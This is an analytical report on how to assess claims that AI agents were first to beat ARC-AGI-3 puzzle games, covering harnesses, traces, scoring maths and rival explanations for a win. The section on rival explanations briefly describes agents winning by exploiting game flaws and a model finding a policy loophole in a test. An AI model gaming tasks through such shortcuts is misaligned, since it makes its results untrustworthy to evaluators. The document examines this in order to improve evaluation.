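# Judging novel behaviour when AI agents beat previously unbeaten environments

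## What a first solve is and what could explain it

A first solve is the first recorded completion of an interactive task by any AI system. Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It completed five puzzle games that no model had previously beaten, according to ARC Prize's results page, *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, relays an account by another language model, which read the record of one game and described Opus 5 turning the visual puzzle into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described this as behaviour that researchers had not seen from a model before.

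All of this can be accurate without explaining why the agents beat the games. Better reasoning could explain it, but so could practice on similar puzzles, more attempts or more helpful surrounding software.

### Agents, environments and records

An agent is an AI model that acts in a sequence of steps, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. The environment is the game, simulated network or other interactive task in which the agent acts until it wins, fails or runs out of budget. The harness is the software between them that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to turn that text into moves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and the harness together.

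A trace is the record of a run's observations, actions, notes and any visible reasoning. It is the main evidence of how an agent finished. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize keeps a trace, including reasoning, for every AI run on its games. The trace has to be kept separate from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment and determines whether the agent finished. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by writing that it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

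A first solve is the first recorded completion of an environment by any AI system within a stated set of systems and test conditions. The set and the conditions must be stated because they determine which completion counts as first. Along with its benchmark, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Before the launch, a team at Duke University and the company Symbolica AI had each built a harness with which a language model completed all three of the games then public. If those systems count, the first completion of those games came earlier than ARC Prize says. ARC Prize's "no model" covers only models tested under its own conditions, with a minimal interface and no game-specific help. Under those conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model with a verified solve, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported.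 It had beaten one game before Opus 5 beat five more.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes turn-based games played on a 64 by 64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, an undo and a click on a single cell, and many games offer only some of these. Nothing in the game changes while the player thinks. Humans see each frame as a picture, while models receive it as text.

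Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model is told, in effect, only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn. It must act to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels, so the player must carry knowledge forward to finish the game.

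The designers tried to keep learned knowledge out of the games. They draw on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions about objects, simple geometry, basic physics and goal-directed agents that humans seem to have from very early in life. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as a picture of a key. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of the ten finished on first sight.

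The 135 games fall into three sets:

- The public set has 25 games, which anyone can play. They are easier than the rest and serve as a demonstration.
- The semi-private set has 55 games, which the Foundation uses to test companies' models over an API, the remote connection through which outside software uses a model. Some risk of leakage remains, because the frames leave the Foundation's computers.
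- The fully private set has another 55 games, reserved for a prize competition. Entrants hand in their code and the Foundation runs it on its own servers, as the game developer Lukas Donkers explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

The five first solves of July 2026 were all in the public set. The Foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier and developers can prepare for them. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% comes from the semi-private set, so it is separate evidence from the first solves, and better evidence on the question of preparation. Scores have since risen much further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% or 99.9% for that model, depending on the harness.

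### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The benchmark rests on an argument that François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the Foundation, made seven years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games, because skill depends heavily on what the builders put into a system and how much it has practised. A developer who can give a system unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data can make it as skilled as the task requires.

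Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

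The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. A task presents situations and scores responses. An "intelligent system" uses that feedback to generate a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task, which must then handle further situations. In these terms, a completed game shows that a good skill program exists, but not what was needed to produce it. A few dozen exploratory moves could lead to the same winning play as a million practice games.

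An obvious complaint, which the writer Pamela McCorduck had described long before, is that whenever a machine does something clever, critics say it was not really thinking. Chollet replied that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and observers are right to infer that ability from the play. A machine may have reached the same level of play by a method that did not require it. He concluded that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

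ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a task. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs on first contact with a game, and doesn't count the model's thinking between actions. The underlying definition treats intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, while granting that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself offered the definition as a useful one among several. Judging a first solve relies only on the part of the argument that critics rarely dispute, which is that a win is weak evidence of reasoning until one knows what the system started with.

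### What "out-of-distribution" leaves unsaid

Developers often call an environment out-of-distribution to say that training did not prepare their agent for it. The phrase comes from statistics. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which training examples come from a probability distribution P_tr(X, Y) and test examples from P_te(X, Y), where X stands for inputs and Y for correct answers. The test is out-of-distribution whenever the two distributions differ.

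Read literally, "out-of-distribution" covers almost any difference from the training data, even a changed colour palette. It also covers tests that no system could pass, because no model can generalise to data with no resemblance to its training. The useful cases lie between these extremes, and researchers need to state the kind and size of the difference. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity lets people believe their progress is general when it holds only in limited cases. They replace the single label with four types of shifted data and give researchers a template for stating the scope of a shift. In most work on classifiers the term refers to new categories, but for game-playing systems it should refer to new inputs, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

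With language models, it is also hard to define what the training corpora leave out, because they are so large. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason for the scarcity of research on the question. The Foundation's claim that its private games are out-of-distribution avoids this problem because it compares their mechanics with those of the public games, and the Foundation made both sets. But the Foundation cannot establish through game design whether either set lies outside what Anthropic or OpenAI trained on.

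We can separate four kinds of difference between interactive tasks. The smallest is a new task instance, such as another level with the same rules and a different layout. Chollet classed success on unseen levels of a familiar game as "local generalization", the weakest kind on his scale.

Handling a new combination of known rules requires more of an agent. SCAN, a test built on a small command language, showed this early on. Models did extremely well on randomly chosen test commands but failed badly when the researchers held out commands by their structure. *The true test dataset for a generalised task* cites SCAN as a case of overfitting to a distribution.

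New rules are mechanics that no training task contained. The Foundation checked for something close to this: its designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The check compares ARC-AGI-3 games only with one another, so it cannot show that a mechanic is missing from the rest of a model's training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a new kind of task. The player has to explore and discover a goal, whereas in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 the player had to produce a missing grid from a few worked examples. A model trained heavily on the older puzzles would be familiar with the coloured grids in the new games, but not with the task.

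### Three claims that reports merge

"The model did something new" can mean that the environment was new to the model, that the result was new among AI systems, or that the strategy was new. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Whether the environment was new to the model is a question about the model's history, and Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who has met the situation before. In "system-centric" generalisation, the system handles situations that it has not itself met. "Developer-aware" generalisation also requires that the developers had not met them, since they could otherwise have built in what they knew. The Foundation wants to measure this stricter kind. For the July games, even the weaker kind is uncertain, because the public games were already online by May 2026, which Anthropic gives as Opus 5's knowledge cutoff.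 The model could therefore have trained on them, but the dates don't show that it did.

The claim that no earlier AI system had achieved the result can be checked against past records, though the answer depends on which systems and conditions count. It is the easiest of the three claims to establish, and it implies the least about the model.

Judging whether the strategy was new requires comparing it with earlier traces, including those of failed runs. The first available comparison casts doubt on the press account of Opus 5. On 1 June, almost eight weeks before Opus 5's release, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described Opus 4.8 working out a reflection rule within the first five frames of the same game. The idea had therefore appeared before Opus 5, though Opus 5 may have taken it much further.

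### Rival explanations of a first solve

The most mundane explanation for a first solve is luck, or more attempts. Agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its chance of at least one success in k runs, which evaluators write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's results from three runs per task on a test of office and software work show that the counting rule can change which model ranks higher. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.6% of runs on average, against 79.9% for Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 solved more of the tasks at least once, 88.0% to 87.0%. If luck explains a first solve, repeat runs should mostly fail, and older models with as many attempts should sometimes succeed. Random play is a much less plausible explanation here, because the Foundation's threshold was that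 it should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for tutorial levels.

A better harness can also produce a first solve without any change to the model. In that case, an older model should improve in the new harness, and the new model should lose its advantage in the old harness. ARC Prize Foundation reports that with the Duke team's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Less specialised changes can also help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

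The agent may also have memorised the solution in training or looked it up during the run. If so, we would expect it to make correct moves before seeing anything to justify them, explore little, and do far worse when someone changes the layout but keeps the rules. The Foundation's replay program is a pure example, since it contains only recorded moves. Recall does not always help, though. Gregory Kamradt, the Foundation's president, told Push to Talk that early models mistook the games for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not abandon that assumption.

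Practice on similar environments is harder to detect than memorisation because the agent does work the game out, but with habits it formed on thousands of similar games. If this explanation is right, gains should be large where the mechanics are familiar and smaller elsewhere. The Decoder reports such a pattern from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Kamradt replied, fairly given how few games were compared, that one weak game may be an isolated regression and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

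An agent may also win by exploiting a flaw. Its trace should then show that it completed the level while bypassing the mechanic the level was built around, often in very few actions, and the method should stop working once the designers fix the flaw. The Foundation expected such cases and capped the credit for any single level, giving the example of a two-action exploit on a level that takes people 20. Exploits are sometimes hard to distinguish from ingenious solutions, and a pass or fail result alone can't separate them. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, which failed the test as written but served the customer better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores need support from the logs, because shortcuts and benchmark artefacts can raise or lower them.

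The agent may instead have carried out a known strategy more reliably than its predecessors. If so, earlier traces should contain the same idea, which the older model abandoned, misapplied or could not sustain over later levels. In ARC Prize's June notes, for example, Opus 4.8 found the reflection rule and got through early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Greater reliability is a real gain in capability, and may be the most important one over a game of six or more levels, but it is not the same as inventing a strategy.

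A strategy counts as new only if a thorough search of earlier traces finds nothing equivalent. It should also recur when the agent plays again, and the agent's later moves should follow from it and fail when the strategy is wrong. A striking passage in the notes of a single run does not meet any of these conditions by itself.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Training on related puzzles might make a model quick to look for symmetry, which would make an old strategy reliable enough to finish a game for the first time. The harness can also shape the strategy. When a model's only reliable memory is the text it writes for itself, compact notation is useful, so an algebraic shorthand may be partly the model's discovery and partly an adaptation to the test. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much each explanation contributed, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence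 against the others.

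## Confirming that an unbeaten environment has been beaten

Before asking why an agent beat an environment, an assessor has to establish that it did and that no comparable system had done so earlier. A recording of the victory screen is only part of the evidence needed. Earlier systems may have had too few tries or too small a budget, random key presses may be enough to win, or the agent may have won only once in many attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because its makers have published a lot of the relevant evidence.

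### Earlier attempts and their budgets

"Unbeaten" describes the history of attempts on an environment as much as the environment itself. It means little when one model has tried a game once, but a great deal when twenty strong models have each tried it fifty times.

Few models have official results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's testing policy limits the verified leaderboard to models it selects, and a commercial provider qualifies only if its API brings in more than $10 million a month. Before Claude Opus 4.8 arrived in June 2026, ARC Prize had tested six models. Outsiders have played the games far more often, but ARC Prize doesn't verify their results by default.

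Some of those outside results conflict with a literal reading of "no model had previously beaten". In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported scoring 98.98% on the 25 public games, using Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in their own harness. ARC Prize has not verified the figure, but the team wrote when GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was still the best verified score, so their result came before Opus 5's five first solves.

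The budget for each attempt also matters, especially the limit on actions. To save money, ARC Prize Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. This lowers the agent's score very little, because a level finished at five times the baseline would earn only 4% anyway. The rule matters more for a first solve, because an agent that would have finished a level at six times the baseline is recorded as failing it and, since levels come in a fixed order, never reaches the later ones. So "no model had beaten this game" means that no selected model had beaten it within five times the human action count on each level. A slow model and one making no progress can look the same in a pass/fail table, so telling them apart requires reading their traces.

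ARC Prize's spending limit is looser in practice than its policy suggests. The policy states that no evaluation run on the semi-private games may cost more than $10,000. Opus 4.8 exceeded that amount, and ARC Prize then announced a hard limit per game. Yet ARC Prize lists twelve GPT-6 Astra runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Anyone comparing Astra with an older model should therefore check whether the older model's run reached a spending limit partway through a game, though the higher spending is no reason to doubt Astra's scores.

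Testing a model at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much it thinks before it acts, can give it extra chances to beat an environment. ARC Prize often tests models this way, and it ran Astra at six settings under each of two harnesses. It had only a short window to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at the High setting.

### Whether people can win, and whether chance can

An environment that no AI system has completed may be broken or unreasonably obscure, so the usual check is to have people try it. ARC Prize Foundation requires that at least two first-time players finish every level, a rule that came out of a testing programme at a centre in San Francisco. The Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games, 135 of which made it into the benchmark. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.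 They had one attempt per game, were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30.

Two independent wins by first-time players show that a game is winnable, but they are weak evidence that most people could win it. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it and the game will pass.

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, completion rates vary widely across the public games. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Adding up the whole table gives 145 complete solves in 342 plays, or 42%. The number of players per game also varies more than the paper's "exactly 10" suggests. Most of the public games had between 10 and 15 players, and one had 54.

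These figures probably understate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many players gave up long before anyone asked them to stop, and an extra $5 is a modest reason to persist. However, the Foundation excluded sessions where people skipped rapidly between games, which would tend to raise the success rate.

An environment can also be too easy to win by accident. The Foundation ran automated players that chose their actions at random, in three stages:

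- A run of up to 50,000 steps checked that no level had a trivial route to victory.
- A run of 1,000,000 steps checked that every level after the tutorial stayed unbeaten.
- Another 1,000,000 steps, across all levels, looked mainly for crashes and other rare defects.

A million steps may not be conclusive, because the number of complete attempts matters more than the number of steps. If a typical attempt lasted 100 steps, a million steps would contain 10,000 attempts. With no wins in those attempts, the true chance of winning could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is above the Foundation's limit of one random win in 10,000.

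The Foundation's software checks the limit by building a map of each level. It begins at the starting position and tries every available action, recording each distinct position as a point and each action as an arrow to the next position. It merges routes that lead to the same position and marks the winning positions. It stops when it has explored everything or reached a cap on time, steps or size. A finished map lets one calculate how often a random player would win, and a partial map still gives bounds on that rate.

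The calculated chance of passing the first level of the game ls20 by pressing keys at random is exactly 1 in 355. That is far above the limit, but the Foundation tolerates it because the first level is a tutorial. A random player would have an even chance of passing that level within about 246 attempts. Random play is much less likely to finish a game. If each of five later levels has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being passed this way, and the chances are independent, the probability of passing all five in a row is at most 1 in 10^20.

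This test can rule out success by random play, but not by systematic search. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and then tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of positions as it played and scored 6.71%. The Foundation describes both as exploring as much as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. After excluding random luck, an assessor therefore still needs to check how many actions the agent took, because this kind of search usually produces a long stretch of unproductive moves.

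### Replaying the win

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. Anyone with the game and the list of actions can confirm a win by replaying the actions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested for this before release by replaying known winning and losing games and checking that the engine reproduced them. It now publishes a replay of each model's run on each game alongside the results.

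A successful replay shows that the actions lead from the ordinary starting position to the end of the last level, but not where the actions came from. The Foundation's own program of recorded human moves would also pass, so it matters who ran the agent. ARC Prize tests commercial models itself, using its own published code and with web search turned off.

ARC Prize reruns the whole system for a small number of outside entries. The entrant must supply a notebook that starts with one click and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize audits the code, swaps in the semi-private games and compares the new score with the public one. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points. This is a much stronger check than a replay because it tests whether the agent can win again, and on games the entrant has not seen.

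### How many runs

A single win or loss is one sample from a range of possible outcomes. ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run. That is understandable given what runs cost, but it limits what one can say about any particular game.

Take the claim that a game was unbeaten. If an agent's chance of success on each run is p, and runs are independent, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

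p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a win | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

After five failures, an agent might still be able to win nearly half the time, and one failure rules out almost nothing. Likewise, one win in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Extra tries make at least one win more likely, so a developer who runs an unreliable agent ten times and publishes the best run can report a first solve that the agent will usually fail to repeat.

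Opus 5's five first solves are stronger evidence together than separately. If Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, each game that only one of them completed would be equally likely to have been completed by either. The chance that Opus 5 completed all five would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If Opus 5 failed the one game that Sol had already completed, the tally would be five to one, and the chance of a result at least that good for Opus 5 would be about 11%. On these numbers alone, luck is unlikely but not excluded. The semi-private results make luck much less plausible as a general explanation, since the best score rose from 7.8% to 30.2% across 55 games. Luck could still explain why Opus 5 completed a particular game and Sol did not.

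Astra's results are also a reason for caution about single runs. Under the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". The low setting may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance, and there is no way to tell which without repeat runs.

Repeating a single game is much cheaper than repeating a whole evaluation. At $10,000 for 55 games, one game costs about $180. Ten more runs of an older model on a disputed game would cost roughly $1,800 and give much better evidence of whether the model could beat it.

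When an environment bears on safety, the number of attempts is part of the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In its multi-step ranges, an agent has to carry out a sequence of actions to complete an attack. The Institute reports how many attempts it ran and how many completed the attack, so readers can estimate the success rate and its uncertainty.

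Suppose an agent completed a cyber range in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 7% to 65%. That is too wide to tell whether the agent is reliable, but an attacker may not need a reliable agent. If the true rate were 30% and the attacker could try five times without being stopped, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. Even one win in ten runs may therefore be a reason for concern on a cyber range, although in a puzzle game it would be a reason to doubt that the agent has mastered the task. Ten failures in ten attempts are also less reassuring than they sound, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

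### How RHAE turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3's official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), measures efficiency, but people often quote it as if it were the share of games a model completed.

The calculation has three steps. For each completed level, let h be the human baseline number of actions and a the number that the agent used. The level score, as ARC Prize Foundation prints it, is:

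S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent gets zero for any level it does not complete. For completed levels, the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, so an agent that uses twice the baseline number of actions gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times the baseline gets 1%.

The second step combines the levels of one game. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its game score is the smaller of two numbers:

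E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k)/(1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + n)]

The first number is a ceiling that depends only on how far the agent got, and the second is the weighted average of its level scores. The total score is the unweighted average of E over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An agent takes 10, 40, 30 and 80 actions on the first four and fails the fifth.

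| Level | Baseline | Agent | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the average is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The ceiling for completing four levels out of five is 10/15, or 66.7%. The average is below that, so the agent's score for the game is 36.7%.

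Suppose another agent completes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. It scores 25%, which is lower than the score of the agent that didn't finish the game. This is reasonable for a measure of efficiency, but it means that nobody can identify first solves from the leaderboard. For example, Opus 5's score of 30.2% doesn't show how many of the semi-private games it completed.

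The paper uses five levels in its formula and examples, although its design rules require at least six. The public games have six to ten levels. With six levels, the weights add up to 21 and the final level is worth 29% of the game, compared with 18% when there are ten levels.

A more serious discrepancy concerns the bonus for beating the human baseline. The printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so the highest possible level score is 1.3225, or about 132%. The paper's text puts the maximum at 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also limits an agent that finds a shortcut to 1.15. This agreement suggests that 115% is the intended limit and that the formula applies the square in the wrong place.

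The difference doesn't affect the example above, because the agent never beat the baseline. It can matter for an agent that is very fast on most levels and slow on one. If an agent completes the first four levels in half the baseline number of actions, then under the printed formula it could take up to 83 actions on the fifth level, against a baseline of 50, and still score 100% for the game. With the 115% limit, it could take at most 59. Anyone recalculating published scores should state which version they used.

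A very high score can be good evidence that an agent completed the games, although a middling one is weak evidence either way. An agent that fails only the last level of a ten-level game loses 18% of that game's score. Astra's best score under the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, averaged over 55 games, so its total shortfall was at most about 8% of a single game's score, even allowing for rounding. Failing the last level would lose that little only in a game with more than 23 levels. Unless the semi-private set contains games that long, Astra must have completed all 55.

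The same reasoning applies to the result from Zeng and colleagues, who reported a score of 98.98% on 25 public games. That is about a quarter of one game short of a perfect score, which leaves room for one unfinished game but not two. If their score is right, older models in another harness had already beaten at least four of the five games that Opus 5 was the first to beat under ARC Prize's conditions. Zeng and colleagues also used a different model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

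### What 100% means

ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that the AI beat every level of every game at or above the efficiency of the median human. However, an agent can score 100% without matching that baseline on every level, because the bonus for fast levels can make up for a slow one. ARC Prize introduced the 115% limit to allow this, after noticing that players who were far better than the baseline on most levels could lose marks for a single weak one.

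The "median human" baseline is also more selective than its name suggests, because the median for each level includes only the players who completed that level. When their number is even, the slower of the two middle players sets the baseline. In the game ft09, four of ten players completed the final level, so the baseline is the third fastest of those four, which is also the third-best performance among all ten. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed to the median because one lucky early choice could set an unrealistic standard.

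This explains how humans can "score 100%" while the average human does not. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. People who got stuck received nothing for the remaining levels, which carry the most weight, and those who finished slowly lost marks because of the squaring. An AI score of 50% on the public games would therefore be about average for a first-time player, and 100% is closer to a competent player who never gets stuck.

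*momom2's shortform* called the original contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", on the grounds that the Foundation kept only games that some people could finish, defined the successful players as 100%, and capped the credit for doing better. This is a fair objection to the headline comparison, which sets a selected group of successful humans against every attempt by the AI, but it doesn't undermine the claim that people can complete the games, which needs only the two solves. Even in March, the gap between the best model and the average tester was large, at 0.5% versus somewhere near 48%, though the scores came from different sets of games.

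The objection about the cap is also correct about the score, since a model at 100% could be level with the human baseline or far ahead of it. The action counts show which. Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort. ARC Prize reported that in that run it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

### The record since March 2026

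The best verified scores under ARC Prize's minimal interface, now called the Standard harness, rose as follows. All are for the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 62.7% |
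| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The report also gives Standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models, is easy to mistake for a continuation of the table. It shows 97.72% for Fable 5.2, 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 match the Provider Adapter scores that Faisal reports, and the figure for Fable 5.2 is well above its Standard score. A reader who confused the two series would conclude that scores under the minimal interface were close to perfect by October, but the best score under that interface was still 62.7%.

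The test conditions also changed. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. The changes to the human baseline and the level cap raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is trivial now but as much as the best model's entire score in March. These changes could not account for a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%, but they do make the first step in the table, from 0.5% to 1.5%, hard to interpret.

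Completed games are less fully recorded than scores. By the end of July, Sol had completed one of the 25 public games and Opus 5 had completed five, for a total of at least six. If the inference from its 99.9% score is right, Astra had completed all the semi-private games under the Provider Adapter by September.

It is also unclear whether the public games were the easier ones to beat. The Foundation's paper describes them as materially easier than the private games, and Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set fit that description. But ARC Prize says the opposite in its current testing policy, that the public games are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. The games may suit newer models differently, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. Until ARC Prize reconciles them, the difficulty of a newly beaten public game is better judged by how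 many people finished it and how far earlier models got than by the set it belongs to.

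## Separating the model from the software around it

GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same 55 games, depending on which of two harnesses ARC Prize used. That 37-point gap is wider than the gap between any two successive record-holders under the Standard harness since March 2026. Before crediting a first solve to a new model, an assessor needs to know how much the software contributed.

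### What a harness can add

The harness controls the model's memory. A language model begins each request with only the text that the harness sends it. Many models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and the harness can pass this on to the next request or drop it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history of a long game exceeds this limit, the harness can delete the oldest messages or have the model summarise them, a step developers call compaction.

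A harness can also let the model run code and search its own history. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game and a harness that writes every observation and action to a log. When the model could only read the log, it scored 23.1%. Adding keyword search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the model write and edit files raised it to 41.2%. With all of these tools but no log, the model scored 24.0%, so neither the log nor the tools helped much alone.

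Some harnesses give the model knowledge from outside the run. People who have played the games can write their strategies into the prompt, or the harness can supply notes from earlier runs. The software vendor Agno discloses that its runs scoring 100% on the public games reused what the agent had learned in previous runs. Agno also gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the knowledge that GPT-5.6 had collected, so the smaller model's score partly reflects GPT-5.6's ability.

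A harness can also play a game several times and keep the best result. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run in the PRO-LONG harness, but scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took the best of five runs on each game. Other harnesses practise first and then replay a finished solution. In Wu's *Kepler* (2026), the agent works out a game and writes a sequence of moves, which the harness then plays for the score without consulting the model. With Opus 5, Kepler scored 100% on the public games. Its scored levels took 7,292 actions, but Wu's logs contain at least 13,688. Wu acknowledges that such a score describes the final performance and not how quickly the agent learned, which is what ARC Prize designed RHAE to measure.

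### Crossing models with harnesses

The way to separate these contributions is to run an older and a newer model in each of two harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran such a test on the 25 public games. Every agent worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could run code. One harness asked the agent to keep a written description of the game's rules, and another also required a working simulation of the game. At the higher of two reasoning effort settings, the scores were:

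| | Description only | Description and simulation | Effect of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.67% | 44.72% | +4.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.51% | 69.70% | −2.81 |
| Effect of the newer model | +31.84 | +24.98 | −6.86 |

The newer model scored 25 to 32 points higher than the older one, whichever harness it used. The simulation raised the older model's score but lowered the newer one's, so it added only 0.6 points on average. The −6.86 in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the amount by which the harness effect changed when the model changed. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulation diverted GPT-5.5's effort from playing the game.

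With one run per game, an interaction of this size could be noise. In another of Rodionov's harnesses, GPT-5.5 scored 4.76% on a game where the same harness had got a perfect score at a different setting. One drop that large lowers a 25-game average by almost four points, so two could produce the whole effect. However, the same calculation at the lower effort setting gives a similar interaction of −7.07, which makes noise less likely, though two estimates are still very few.

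Holding the budget fixed is hard because a budget can limit actions, tokens or money. Rodionov's most demanding harness, which had the agent check its simulation against everything it had observed, came first at every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the harness that required only a description. The action limit can matter even more. Fox and colleagues' harness scored 82.1% with Claude Fable 5 at 500 actions per game and 97.4% at 2,000, counting the better of two runs each time.

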